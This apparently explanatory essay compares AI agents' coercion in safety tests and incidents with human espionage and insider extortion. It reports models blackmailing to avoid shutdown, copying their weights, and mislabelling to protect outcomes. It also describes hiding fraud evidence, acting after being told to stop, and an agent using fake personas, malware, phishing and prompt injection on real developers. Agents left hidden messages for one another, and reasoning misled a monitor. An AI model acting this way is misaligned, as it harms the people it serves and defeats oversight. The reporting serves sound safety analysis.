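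All 24 espionage runs ended in a clear refusal. The blackmail result is less certain because, under the longer prompt, the models wrote so much that all 12 blackmail runs hit the length limit before the final step. Cooper and Velásquez report that the reasoning in these runs was already rejecting blackmail, which is probably right, but a run that stops early can't contain a harmful final action. That leaves at most three complete blackmail runs per model. A model that blackmailed 60% of the time would still complete three runs without blackmail about once in 16 attempts. At the 2025 rates of 79% or more, this would happen less than once in a hundred. The rate has therefore dropped for these models, but the replication has too few complete runs to show that it is close to zero.

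Three of the four were also cheaper models, not their developers' strongest. For models from companies other than Anthropic, this is thin evidence.

Cooper and Velásquez think the models most likely refused because the scenarios have been public long enough for every developer's training to cover them. They conclude that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. Anthropic had put the full code for the study online, and later said it had released the materials for other developers and outside researchers to use. A newer model could also have seen the many articles about the test in its training data. *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports that Anthropic acknowledged that prior knowledge of the test could affect the newer results.

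Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios similar to the evaluation, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, though, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. A near-zero score can result from training on similar cases, so it does not by itself show how a model will behave with a different kind of secret.

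### A founder's secret: new tests in 2026

Lynch and colleagues looked for failures in new simulations, using models from six developers. One test gave the AI agent a secret about its own user. Marcus, a fictional founder closing his start-up, asks the AI agent on his laptop to tell investors how much money they will share. The company's files show a $35,000 payment to Marcus himself and contain a note from the company's lawyer telling him not to send the notice until she has approved the figure.

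In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent the notice to all 11 investors. When one questioned the figure, the model drafted a reply that left out the payment, and it later removed the payment from the file at Marcus's request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite old board minutes to show that the board had approved the money.

In another run, the same model turned against Marcus. After sending the notice, it found stronger evidence and passed information from his laptop to the lawyer. It later warned investors not to rely on the figure, even though Marcus had told it to stop taking actions.

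In the second run, the model disclosed what it knew without offering to keep quiet in return for anything, so it did not coerce anyone. Lynch and colleagues still count this as a failure because a disclosure can't be undone and the model might be wrong about its user's guilt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's published principles for Claude both call for the model to refuse further help instead. Anthropic had already reported similar behaviour in 2025. When Claude Opus 4's instructions encouraged it to take initiative and its users were doing something seriously wrong, it would frequently take steps such as locking them out of systems or emailing the press and the police.

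In all 20 of its runs, DeepSeek V4 altered records in a way that could hide evidence against Marcus. Grok 4.3 did so in 19 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none.

Lynch and colleagues describe a related simulation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and used it to help a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. Training a model not to threaten people for its own ends would not necessarily prevent this kind of help, because the model may treat finding the file as part of its assigned task.

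Besides the fraud scenario, the four main case studies cover sabotage, dishonest grading of other models and coaching people to disclose confidential information. None centres on a model blackmailing someone to save itself. The results can't be used to rank models, because the researchers deliberately searched for failures and often adjusted a scenario to suit the model they were testing. Much of the work on the fraud scenario used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so another model's low score may only mean that nobody had found the version that would make it fail.

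### What Anthropic changed in training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer version of Anthropic's May 2026 account, explains that Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment the company assessed during training. Blackmail was one of several problems that came up, and the company then looked for its cause.

Anthropic considered two possible sources of the behaviour. The later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, might have accidentally rewarded it, or the model might have picked it up from the text it first learned from and the later stages had failed to remove it. Anthropic now thinks the second is largely responsible. Almost all of its alignment training at the time consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. This had worked for chatbots, but good conduct in conversation did not fully carry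 over when the model could send emails itself. When the company ran a reduced version of that training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

Anthropic then compared how several kinds of training data affected Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Training on examples in which the model resisted a similar temptation reduced the average only from 22% to 15%. When the company rewrote these examples so that the model also reasoned about its values and ethics, the average fell to 3%.

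In another set of examples, which did not resemble the tests, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of this material had the same effect as a set 28 times as large that imitated the tests, and generalised better to a broader assessment of the model's behaviour.

In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations also helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools.

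The developer made these measurements on its own models, and they do not show how much each change contributed to the released versions' perfect scores. Anthropic also says that its auditing can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. Cooper and Velásquez infer from the refusals that other developers' training now covers these scenarios, but this is a guess rather than a disclosure by the companies.

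### The objection that the models had no good options

Critics of the 2025 results can point out that the researchers blocked every honest way of influencing the decision, placed the secret close to the news of the shutdown, and then counted how often the model connected the two. Willison noticed that one change recorded in the published code is described as "better murder prompt", which suggests that the team revised at least that scenario to get a stronger result. On this view, the 96% rate mainly measures how well the researchers designed the scenario to produce that behavior.

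Anthropic replies that the models could have harmlessly accepted the shutdown, but "consistently chose harm over failure". This is a good answer to the claim that the scenario forced the models to blackmail someone, since blackmail is wrong even when a person has no honest way to keep their job. It doesn't answer the complaint about frequency. When the study appeared, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use, and these simulations don't show whether AI agents have put pressure on real people since then.

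The researchers themselves raised a related problem, which they called a "Chekhov's gun" effect. Their prompts put many important facts side by side, and the model may have been inclined to use everything it received, as a reader expects a gun on the wall in the first act of a play to go off later.

The server-room scenario offers a partial check. The researchers also ran a version in which the model had no reason to want the executive dead, and they charted only models that cancelled the emergency call in at most 1% of those runs. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the call in 94% of runs when it had a motive, compared with at most 1% when it did not. If having a cancellation code were enough to make the model use it, it should have done so in both versions. However, this check concerns a different act from blackmail, and it excludes models that cancelled the call in more than 1% of runs without a motive.

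The instructions may also have influenced the models' behaviour. Before Claude Opus 4 was released, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that an early version readily schemed and deceived, but most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic attributed much of that result to the early version being too obedient to harmful instructions, a problem it later reduced. But obedience can't fully explain the blackmail, because models in the June study often went ahead with it after being explicitly ordered not to do harm.

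### Goal, survival or story?

One of several explanations researchers have proposed for the blackmail is that the models were pursuing the goal in their instructions and treated the threat as a means to it. The study supports this, since a goal conflict was enough to trigger harmful behaviour even when nobody planned to replace the model. In the server-room scenario, GPT-4.5 Preview reasoned that the executive's death would secure "continued American-focused AI guidance".

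A 2026 experiment gives firmer evidence that expected consequences can drive what a model does. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model had always refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of its answers. When the prompt said that the opposite label would be used this way, it gave the wrong label in 3.3%. The transcripts were identical, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. Giving a false label is very different from blackmail, but the experiment shows a model acting to protect an outcome when nobody had threatened to shut it down.

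Goal pursuit does not easily explain the 84% result in the original system card, because a more capable successor with the same values should have advanced Claude Opus 4's goals. The result fits better with self-preservation, the idea that the model was trying to stay in operation for its own sake.

However, Anthropic found little sign of such a drive elsewhere. The final model usually stated harmless goals, and when it misbehaved, its actions did not suggest one consistent aim. The behaviour appeared when a scenario both threatened the model and prompted it to think about its survival, but not during ordinary work on AI safety, where the question could also have come up. In one rare case, the model copied its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an outside server after finding evidence that its developer would retrain it for Wagner, the Russian military company. Its recorded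 reason was to preserve a version without military training. That is closer to protecting its values than itself, although Anthropic admits that the scenario stretched plausibility.

The model may instead have been acting out a familiar story. Many fictional machines resist being switched off, and the scenario gives the model a villain's motive and a secret to exploit. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved like the deceptive AI in transcripts from an earlier research paper, probably because those transcripts were in its training data. The company's remedy, quoted by Willison (2025) in *System Card*, was to train the model on the paper's prompts with answers modelled on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had not picked up the role. This largely removed the behaviour. Anthropic also began to mark its published transcripts so that developers could leave them out of future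 training data.

This explanation also fits the fall in blackmail after training on stories about well-behaved AI systems, and Anthropic's view that the behaviour came from the original training text. But the stories were mixed with documents about Claude's principles, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a better character to imitate from the effect of clearer rules. Training on examples in which the model advised people about their own dilemmas also reduced blackmail substantially, even though the AI was not the main character in them.

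Which explanation is right affects what a developer should try to fix, even though the executive would receive the same email either way. If the model is following a story, better examples in training may be enough, but if it is pursuing a goal, it could reach the same decision in a situation that doesn't resemble a story.

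## Have AI agents put pressure on real people?

In July 2026 an AI agent spent about a day and a half trying to get malicious code into real software. It invented people, wrote to developers under false names and argued in public with a student who had found the malware. This happened during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that assesses advanced models, and nobody there had told the agent to deceive anyone.

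The case involved pressure on real people but not blackmail. A blackmailer threatens harm unless the target gives in. A reputational attack damages someone's standing, with or without a demand. Deceptive pressure uses lies to make giving in seem reasonable, such as by surrounding the target with invented people who all agree. Of the three, only blackmail is always coercion as defined here.

### The test at the UK AI Security Institute

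AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges it was comparing. Cyber ranges are simulated networks where an AI agent has to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* reports 19 actions, across 10 runs, in which an agent went beyond the test and acted on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
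|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The most serious case began with a mistake by an AI agent running Mythos 5. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent noticed that a developer's email address used an internet domain that had also appeared in its test environment. It wrongly concluded that two of the developer's public projects offered a way into the system it had to break into.

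One of these was myNetwork, a network-scanning program on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The AI agent submitted malware in a change it described as a crash fix. AISI calls this an attempted supply-chain attack, because tampering with a program can compromise the people who use it.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to contribute to after more than 20 internship rejections. He saw the change and posted a warning. He later described what followed to Reuters, and NDTV published the Reuters story as *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*. The AI agent replied that its change was harmless, but it also altered the code and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing. A second account then joined the discussion as Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany. "Brandt"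 claimed to have reviewed the code independently and urged the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, to accept it.

The same AI agent controlled both accounts. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a figure from AISI's technical paper that includes a summary of the model's reasoning. According to the summary, the model planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that the two would look independent. The plan makes sense only as a way to mislead readers, so the false statements are hard to explain as confusion about the code.

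A supporting voice like this one counts as social proof in Burkett's framework for recruiting human sources. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He ran the code in an isolated environment and checked it with help from Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which helped to expose another Claude model. He stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

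The AI agent was also privately emailing two developers under invented identities, and some of the messages contained malicious downloads. It was trying to get login details that would let it approve the change itself. It also attempted a prompt injection by hiding instructions in a bug report for the developer's AI coding assistant to read. After Demir's warning, it considered starting again under a new name.

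AISI found out on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, although the AI agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where a wary member of the public was testing the agent's code. AISI says that in several cases the attempt failed only because people were vigilant.

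The maintainer was an insider in the sense used here, with authorised access to the project, while the AI agent was an outsider that needed that access. The case is therefore closer to a foreign service's approach to an official than to the laboratory blackmail tests, where the AI agent already had access and threatened one of its own principals. But the AI agent was seeking one decision rather than trying to recruit the maintainer, who didn't know what they were approving.

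### Messages left for other AI agents

One AI agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later AI agents found and used them. They also used a GitHub project as a message board. In Willison's reproduction of the figure, one message was disguised as an automated notice and told whichever AI agent read it next that the malicious change was approved and waiting to be added.

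OpenAI researchers described similar behaviour at a security conference in August 2026. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the company's agents had used an internal store of software packages as a message board for weeks, sharing login details and dividing up work. The agents built another board after the company deleted the first.

Given the AISI messages, the nine Mythos 5 runs were not necessarily nine independent decisions to go beyond the test, because an AI agent that finds an account ready for use doesn't have to decide to create one. AISI also says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by one AI agent. Nine runs out of 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would go beyond the test if it started alone.

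The offers of collaboration weren't recruitment either, because the AI agents had the same task and operator. A human parallel would be colleagues sharing a stolen key.

### How much the test conditions explain

AISI thinks the AI agent did all this to complete its task. The institute had left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block misuse. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. Nobody had set up live monitoring for the test, so AISI's security team noticed the traffic through general monitoring.

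In some runs, AISI also mistakenly gave the AI agents the easier range's instructions for the harder range, which led them to treat the task as impossible within the rules. But the mistake can't be the whole explanation, since agents in other runs went beyond the test even with the instructions they needed.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to calling this an AI "going rogue". "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. She thinks the phrase obscures the human decisions that made the incident possible. Willison likewise found attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considered a lack of monitoring the common failure in this and other recent incidents.

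Their criticism explains much of the agent's behavior. Human attackers also lie to people, and a model that has learned about hacking will have learned about that too. But the assignment was to retrieve data from a simulated network, and the AI agent targeted people who had nothing to do with it.

The conditions also don't explain why models behaved so differently. Anthropic replayed the incident by starting models partway through the original transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models under similar conditions. The original run went badly wrong, so 83% is not the chance of an attack in a fresh run. But the gap between models suggests that something about Mythos 5 made it more likely to attack.

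Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, draws a more worrying conclusion from similar behaviour in several developers' models. He told Scientific American that companies have strong financial reasons to prevent this behaviour, "and they still can't do it."

### Whether the model knew that its targets were real

In August, AISI could not say how far the AI agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. In its reasoning text, the agent seemed to recognise at some points that it was acting in the real world, and at others to treat everything as part of the test.

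AISI and Anthropic published separate follow-up analyses on 23 October. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the original evaluation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. As The Indian Express describes in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall.

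Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. In its reasoning, it often decided on invalid grounds that the people were simulated, but it never argued on invalid grounds that a target was real. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the reasoning favoured conclusions that allowed the model to continue.

The people in these experiments were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct even when its argument was bad. It may have detected signs of a simulation that it didn't write down. The original incident gives some reason to doubt this, because there the model used the same kind of argument about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

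The result also differs from Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test, in which Claude Opus 4 made more threats when it had written that the situation was real. An organisation therefore can't assume that its AI agent will behave better once someone tells it that real people are involved.

Invalid reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. AISI found similar behaviour in other developers' models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All of these experiments involved cybersecurity tasks. AISI says a model's written reasoning alone can't establish what caused its actions.

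Neither analysis was fully independent, since AISI was examining its own test and Anthropic its own model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) traces the model's behaviour in the same nine runs that AISI had identified. In August AISI said it intended to work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on a third-party review, but METR doesn't appear to have published one by late October. Anthropic has also investigated four other incidents, in which an evaluation partner's tests had internet access by mistake, but that investigation excludes the AISI case.

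### An AI agent's attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an AI agent built with OpenClaw. The agent then published a hostile article about him. Anthropic cites the dispute as a real-world warning and says the agent was trying to coerce him into reversing his decision.

The article was clearly a reputational attack, but that alone does not make it coercion. The maintainer could read the article only after the AI agent had published it, so he could not avoid that harm by giving in. The AI agent would have been coercing him if it had offered to take the article down if he accepted the code, or had suggested that more would follow. Otherwise, the article may have been retaliation or an attempt to turn other people against his decision.

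Anthropic's description is second-hand, and the purpose it gives is an interpretation of the AI agent's behaviour. Testing that interpretation would require the article, the maintainer's account and the AI agent's logs, including any instructions from the person running it. If that person asked for the attack, the case would be better evidence of people using AI agents to harass others than of how AI agents behave when someone refuses them.

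Even so, the dispute is a plausible example of something the laboratory tests did not cover. A model can attack someone's reputation with public information or invented claims, without access to a private mailbox. The target doesn't need to have a secret either, so a security check that looks only for hidden affairs or debts would not identify who is vulnerable.

### An investor's story about workplace blackmail

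Only one of these cases would clearly be attempted blackmail, and it has the weakest evidence. Barmak Meftah, a partner at the investment firm Ballistic Ventures, described it on a TechCrunch podcast in January 2026. According to Inc. Russia's account of the interview, an employee tried to stop an AI agent from doing something, and the agent searched the employee's mailbox, found compromising emails and threatened to send them to the board of directors.

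Meftah said that the AI agent was doing the right thing from its own point of view, because it was trying to protect the user and the company. The account doesn't name the employee, the company or the model, so outsiders have no obvious way to check it. His firm has invested in Witness AI, which sells software for monitoring and controlling companies' use of AI and raised $58 million in the same week. The investment gave him a commercial reason to tell the story, though it may still be true.

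The story also closely resembles a test that Anthropic had published seven months earlier. Both involve a mailbox, a damaging secret and a threat to tell the target's superiors. A real AI agent might well behave like the tested ones, but someone could also easily have heard about the experiment and passed it on as an event at a real company. The lack of confirmation doesn't settle the matter either, because a company that had gone through this would have good reasons to keep quiet. The message itself, or a statement from the employer, would be much better evidence.

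### Could an intelligence service use AI to approach insiders?

In all of these cases the AI agent was apparently pursuing its own task. An intelligence service could instead assign an AI agent to find and befriend people with access to secrets. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, has proposed that US agencies develop this ability.

SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* describes hypothetical AI systems that would pick out possible sources, study their motives and talk to them for months under invented identities. In its fictional example, set in 2028, a system identifies a frustrated researcher in a foreign ministry and, once a human officer approves the first contact, starts a conversation with him on a technical message board. The officer takes over when the researcher shows interest and arranges to meet him in person.

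One intelligence officer can develop only a few relationships at a time, but SCSP thinks an AI system could handle hundreds of early conversations with potential recruits at once. Even if most approaches fail, a service that can make many more of them might find the few people willing to talk. It would also leave many more traces, and anyone it approached could report the contact to a security officer.

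SCSP wants a human to make the final decisions about whom to target and whether to recruit them, and to approve any high-risk task. A named officer would be responsible for what the system did. SCSP worries that an AI might exploit a personal tragedy or pretend to be in love because that was the most efficient approach. It also warns that a source might feel betrayed and stop cooperating if he discovers that he risked his life because of what a machine told him.

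These controls can be hard to apply because recruitment doesn't always have a clear moment of decision, as Kuo's gradual approach to Bergersen showed. If an AI system handled the early months of such a relationship, a human might formally approve a recruitment that had largely happened already. A service that didn't share SCSP's ethical concerns would also have no need to adopt its limits.

SCSP says that no algorithm can build the trust needed to persuade someone to betray their country, but elsewhere it describes an AI keeping up friendly conversation until it has gained a target's trust. The example is fiction, and the proposal draws on expert workshops and published sources, so it doesn't provide a measured success rate that could show which view is right.

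Researchers have found that language models can shift people's stated opinions in a short conversation, but people risk little by changing an opinion. A recruited source has to commit a crime, hide it from colleagues and family, and often keep doing both for years. The persuasion finding is therefore stronger evidence that an AI could start a relationship with an official than that it could recruit and handle one by itself.

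AI may therefore suit the cheap, short-term recruitment that Lindskog describes in Europe better than the recruitment of insiders with state secrets. A service can use software to arrange and pay for a single job without imitating a long friendship. This is an inference from how such jobs work, since the European study doesn't measure how many recruits dealt with an AI.

### Evidence that states already do this

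SCSP says that America's main adversaries "are already moving to deploy" AI for work with human sources, but then says that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran should be expected to "begin" using it to identify recruits within US agencies. The second statement is a forecast, so together the two are weak evidence that any of these countries has recruited someone this way.

A Polish article on the Swedish espionage study mentions AI-generated romantic personas. These would be a clearer example, but the article describes only a general practice. It would take something like a court case, with the messages in evidence, to show who operated a persona, how much of the conversation a human wrote and whether the target handed anything over.

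Such cases may be hard to find even if the practice is common. Demir thought he was arguing with a human until AISI contacted him, and AISI could tell him it was an AI agent only because it had the agent's records. An official who receives friendly messages from a foreign service has no such records, and may report a suspicious stranger without learning that the stranger was a program.

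## What does the exchange of roles change?

Soviet intelligence used compromising photographs to coerce John Vassall, who had access to naval papers. In the laboratory tests, the AI agent had both the access and the leverage, because the mailbox it managed contained the executive's secret. No foreign service had to find, compromise or approach him.

The exchange of roles changes who is at risk. A foreign service that wants secrets looks for people who can reach them, and has little use for an indebted clerk who can't. An AI agent that already has access doesn't need anyone else's clearance. In the tests, the executive was a target because he could cancel the shutdown. In a ministry, the person with that power might be a contractor who maintains the software or a finance officer who decides whether to renew the licence. The most exposed people are those who have some control over the AI agent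 and whose private lives it can read about. Some of them may never have used the agent, because it can read messages they sent to a colleague if it has access to that colleague's mailbox.

An AI agent may also make a different demand, such as to be kept in operation. An executive who gives in only has to leave things as they are. He doesn't copy a file, meet a stranger or receive money, so he leaves little of the evidence that investigators look for in an espionage case. The harm could still be serious if a military command had decided to withdraw the system because it was unreliable.

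An AI agent is in one respect weaker than a foreign service. Vassall could not take the photographs from the officers who held them, but an executive may be able to close the agent's email account within minutes. The agent then can't carry out its threat unless it has already scheduled a message or copied the secret elsewhere. If it reveals the secret first, it loses its leverage. The threat therefore works best on someone who can't quickly cut off the agent's access, or who believes the message will go out anyway.

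Security vetting covers debts, relationships and foreign relatives because a foreign service could exploit them. It can also help when the coercer is an AI agent, since an official who has already told her employer about an affair has less to fear from exposure. But vetting examines the people who might be coerced, and its questions about debts and relatives don't apply to an AI agent. Herbig includes personal crises and triggers among the insights into espionage from research on insider threats. In the blackmail tests, the corresponding event was an email about shutting the model down, which no interview with staff would have revealed.

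Vetting also creates files that record the secrets and weaknesses of everyone who has a clearance. If an organisation uses an AI agent to process these files, the agent can read all of them.

### Employees who extorted their employers

In the tests, an AI agent acted as an insider and threatened one of its own principals, much as some human insiders have done. This is not an exact reversal of the Vassall case, which would require a clerk to blackmail Soviet intelligence.

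Cameron Curry worked for about six months as a contract data analyst at Brightly Software, a company owned by Siemens. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Charlotte Man For Cyber Extortion Scheme* (2026), he began planning the extortion after learning that his contract would not be renewed. He used his access to take personnel and company records. Between December 2023 and January 2024, he sent more than 60 emails under the name "Loot", threatening to release the data unless the company paid him $2.5 million in cryptocurrency.

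CyberScoop's *Tech contractor for Brightly Software sentenced to 2 years in prison* reports that Curry presented the emails as a campaign for salary transparency. He claimed the payroll data showed unfair pay differences and said he would tell employees how to bring discrimination claims. He also threatened to report the breach to the US financial regulator. Some messages used personal details from the files, including a claim that one member of the legal team was not getting a bonus when most senior colleagues were. Reporting a breach to a regulator can be legitimate, but Curry offered to keep quiet for money, which made it a threat.

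The company told the FBI within days and eventually paid him $7,540.92, about 0.3% of his demand. He had linked the ransom account to his mother's and sister's debit cards. A jury convicted him of six counts of extortion, and he received a two-year sentence.

Like the models in the tests, Curry learned that he would be replaced or dropped before he made any threats, and he got his leverage through his ordinary work. But he asked for money, not for his job back. He also started sending threats only after his last day, when closing his account could no longer help because he had already copied the data.

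The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* describes how Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer, downloaded gigabytes of his employer's data in December 2020 while interviewing for a job elsewhere. He changed how long the company kept its logs to leave less evidence, and renamed files so that colleagues would seem responsible. The company then put him on the team repairing the damage, and while on that team he wrote to the company as an anonymous outside hacker and demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million.

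When the company refused, Sharp published some of the files. After the FBI searched his home, he posed as a whistleblower and gave journalists a false account of the breach. The company's share price fell by about 20%. He pleaded guilty to damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI. He did not plead guilty to a separate extortion charge, so he would not appear in a count of extortion convictions.

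Sharp's disguise is the most useful part of the case for thinking about AI agents. Anyone who believed the ransom note would have looked for an intruder, while Sharp was helping with the search. The models in the blackmail tests generally wrote openly as themselves, but the AI agent in the UK test invented people to support its story. An organisation that receives an anonymous threat can't safely assume that an outsider sent it, and might ask the AI agent responsible to help investigate.

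### North Korean IT workers

North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at foreign companies by hiding who they are, and their earnings go to the regime. In January 2025, the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) warned that some had extorted companies that discovered them on their networks. The workers held stolen data and code for ransom, and sometimes published a company's code. The FBI does not say how many companies received ransom demands. On the day of that warning, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) announced an indictment of two North Korean nationals and three alleged helpers over a remote-work scheme, though an indictment is only an accusation.

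These workers serve a foreign principal from the start, as a spy does, but their leverage comes from the access the company gave them, as Curry's did. A worker who wants to keep his salary has a reason to stay quiet only until the company discovers who he is.

Preparation for coercion can look like normal work. The FBI says the workers copied company code to their own accounts, a practice it describes as not uncommon among software developers. An AI agent that opens thousands of emails is likewise doing its job, so counting the emails it reads would give a supervisor very little idea of whether it will use one as a threat.

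### J. Edgar Hoover: the record and the reputation

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI for 48 years, until his death in 1972. Many people believed that presidents and members of Congress kept him in office because he knew their secrets. His case is in one way closer to the model tests than Curry's, because he supposedly wanted to keep his job.

Gale, which publishes a collection of Hoover's files, counts 164 that he kept in his own office. Most contain derogatory material, and they include a congressional category. The historian Beverly Gage says in PBS's *Beverly Gage* that Hoover had files on high political figures, and that after his death his secretary immediately began destroying his personal files, as he had instructed. The surviving record therefore lacks files that might have contained evidence of blackmail.

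The best-documented use of the files was to serve the people in power. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry of the 1970s, found in *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* that White House officials had asked the FBI for information about their opponents and received it. In the last days of the 1964 election campaign, an aide to President Johnson requested checks on everyone in the Senate office of Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater. The Johnson White House also received reports on authors who had criticised the official investigation of President Kennedy's murder, and some of these reports included damaging details about the authors' private lives. Hoover sometimes sent such material without being asked. The committee concluded that this strengthened the FBI's position whichever party was in power.

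In these cases Hoover offered the president something useful, so his influence over the president came from reward, regardless of the harm to the people in the files.

The FBI also used a secret as a threat. It recorded Martin Luther King's extramarital affairs through hidden microphones and sent him a tape with an anonymous letter. According to Snopes' *Did the FBI Send MLK a Letter Telling Him To Kill Himself?*, the letter said he would be exposed in 34 days and had only one way out. King believed the writer wanted him to kill himself. The Senate committee later confirmed that the letter came from the FBI.

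Accounts differ on who in the FBI was responsible for the letter. Snopes writes that William Sullivan, a senior official, admitted involvement. Pruitt writes on History.com that investigators found a draft in Sullivan's files, but that Sullivan denied knowing about it and suggested it was Hoover's work. The letter shows that the FBI was willing to threaten someone with exposure, but King was outside the government, so it doesn't show that Hoover kept his job by threatening those who could dismiss him.

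The evidence for that is mainly testimony. In an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2022), the journalist Ronald Kessler quotes Sullivan as saying that Hoover would send someone to tell a senator about damaging information that the FBI had come across "by chance". Another former official, Lawrence Heim, confirmed such visits but said that nobody had ever claimed to have been blackmailed. Kessler replies that victims of blackmail have good reason to keep quiet. That might explain the lack of complaints, but a lack of complaints is not evidence that the blackmail happened.

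The most specific account comes from Roy Elson, an aide to Senator Carl Hayden. He said that in the early 1960s Cartha DeLoach, the FBI's liaison with Congress, wanted extra money for a new headquarters and hinted that he had information about Elson's sex life. Elson suggested that they discuss it with the senator and told DeLoach to bring any photographs. DeLoach backed off and said he was joking. If Elson's account is accurate, DeLoach tried to coerce someone with influence over the Bureau's budget, and failed because Elson did not expect the senator to be shocked.

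Gage thinks the files were only one source of Hoover's power, alongside his political relationships, his public relations and the organisation he built. Time likewise mentions his popular following before his ability to retaliate. Kessler calls Gage's book "malarkey", but his interviews do not refute her main point, since a director can intimidate some politicians and still keep his post mostly because many others want him there.

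Hoover's reputation could also keep people quiet without a threat. The Church Committee found that politicians widely, and correctly, believed that the FBI had access to damaging information about them, and that this created what Congressman Hale Boggs called "fear". On Nozick's account, someone who kept quiet out of this fear alone would not have been coerced, because nobody had told them what would happen if they spoke.

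Something similar could happen in an office where an AI agent reads everyone's mail. An official who has heard about the blackmail tests might hesitate to recommend shutting the agent down, even if it would never threaten anyone. Testing the agent would not detect this hesitation, because it comes from the official's beliefs about the agent.

### How much of a reversal is it?

| Case | Source of the leverage | Person or body threatened | What the coercer wanted |
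|---|---|---|---|
| John Vassall | A sexual encounter that Soviet intelligence arranged | An embassy clerk | Secret documents |
| Laboratory blackmail tests | Emails that the AI agent managed | An executive who could shut it down | To stay in operation |
| Cameron Curry | Records from his work | The company he had just left | $2.5 million |
| Nickolas Sharp | Data he could reach as a developer | His current employer | About $1.9 million |
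| North Korean IT workers | Code and data from their jobs | The companies that had hired them | Ransom |
| Roy Elson's account of the FBI | Information about his private life | A senator's aide | Money for a headquarters |

In the model tests the insider is the coercer, whereas Vassall was the target. The tests differ little from the cases of Curry and Sharp, except that the insider is a machine. An organisation that already plans for extortion by its own staff has therefore already considered most of this problem, unlike one that thinks only about foreign recruiters.

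An AI coercer still differs from a human one in deterrence and scale. Sharp hid his identity because he could go to prison, and that prospect presumably deters many others. A court can't imprison a model. The same model may also work in thousands of organisations at once. Curry's crime is almost no evidence of what another data analyst would do, but a model that blackmails an executive in one company may well do so in another that gives it similar access and instructions. However, a developer that finds the problem can retrain the model for every organisation that uses it.

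These cases do not show how common such extortion is. They are known because a company, a court or a former official described them, so they would not include a firm that quietly paid off an employee.

### Disloyal insider, faulty tool or actor?

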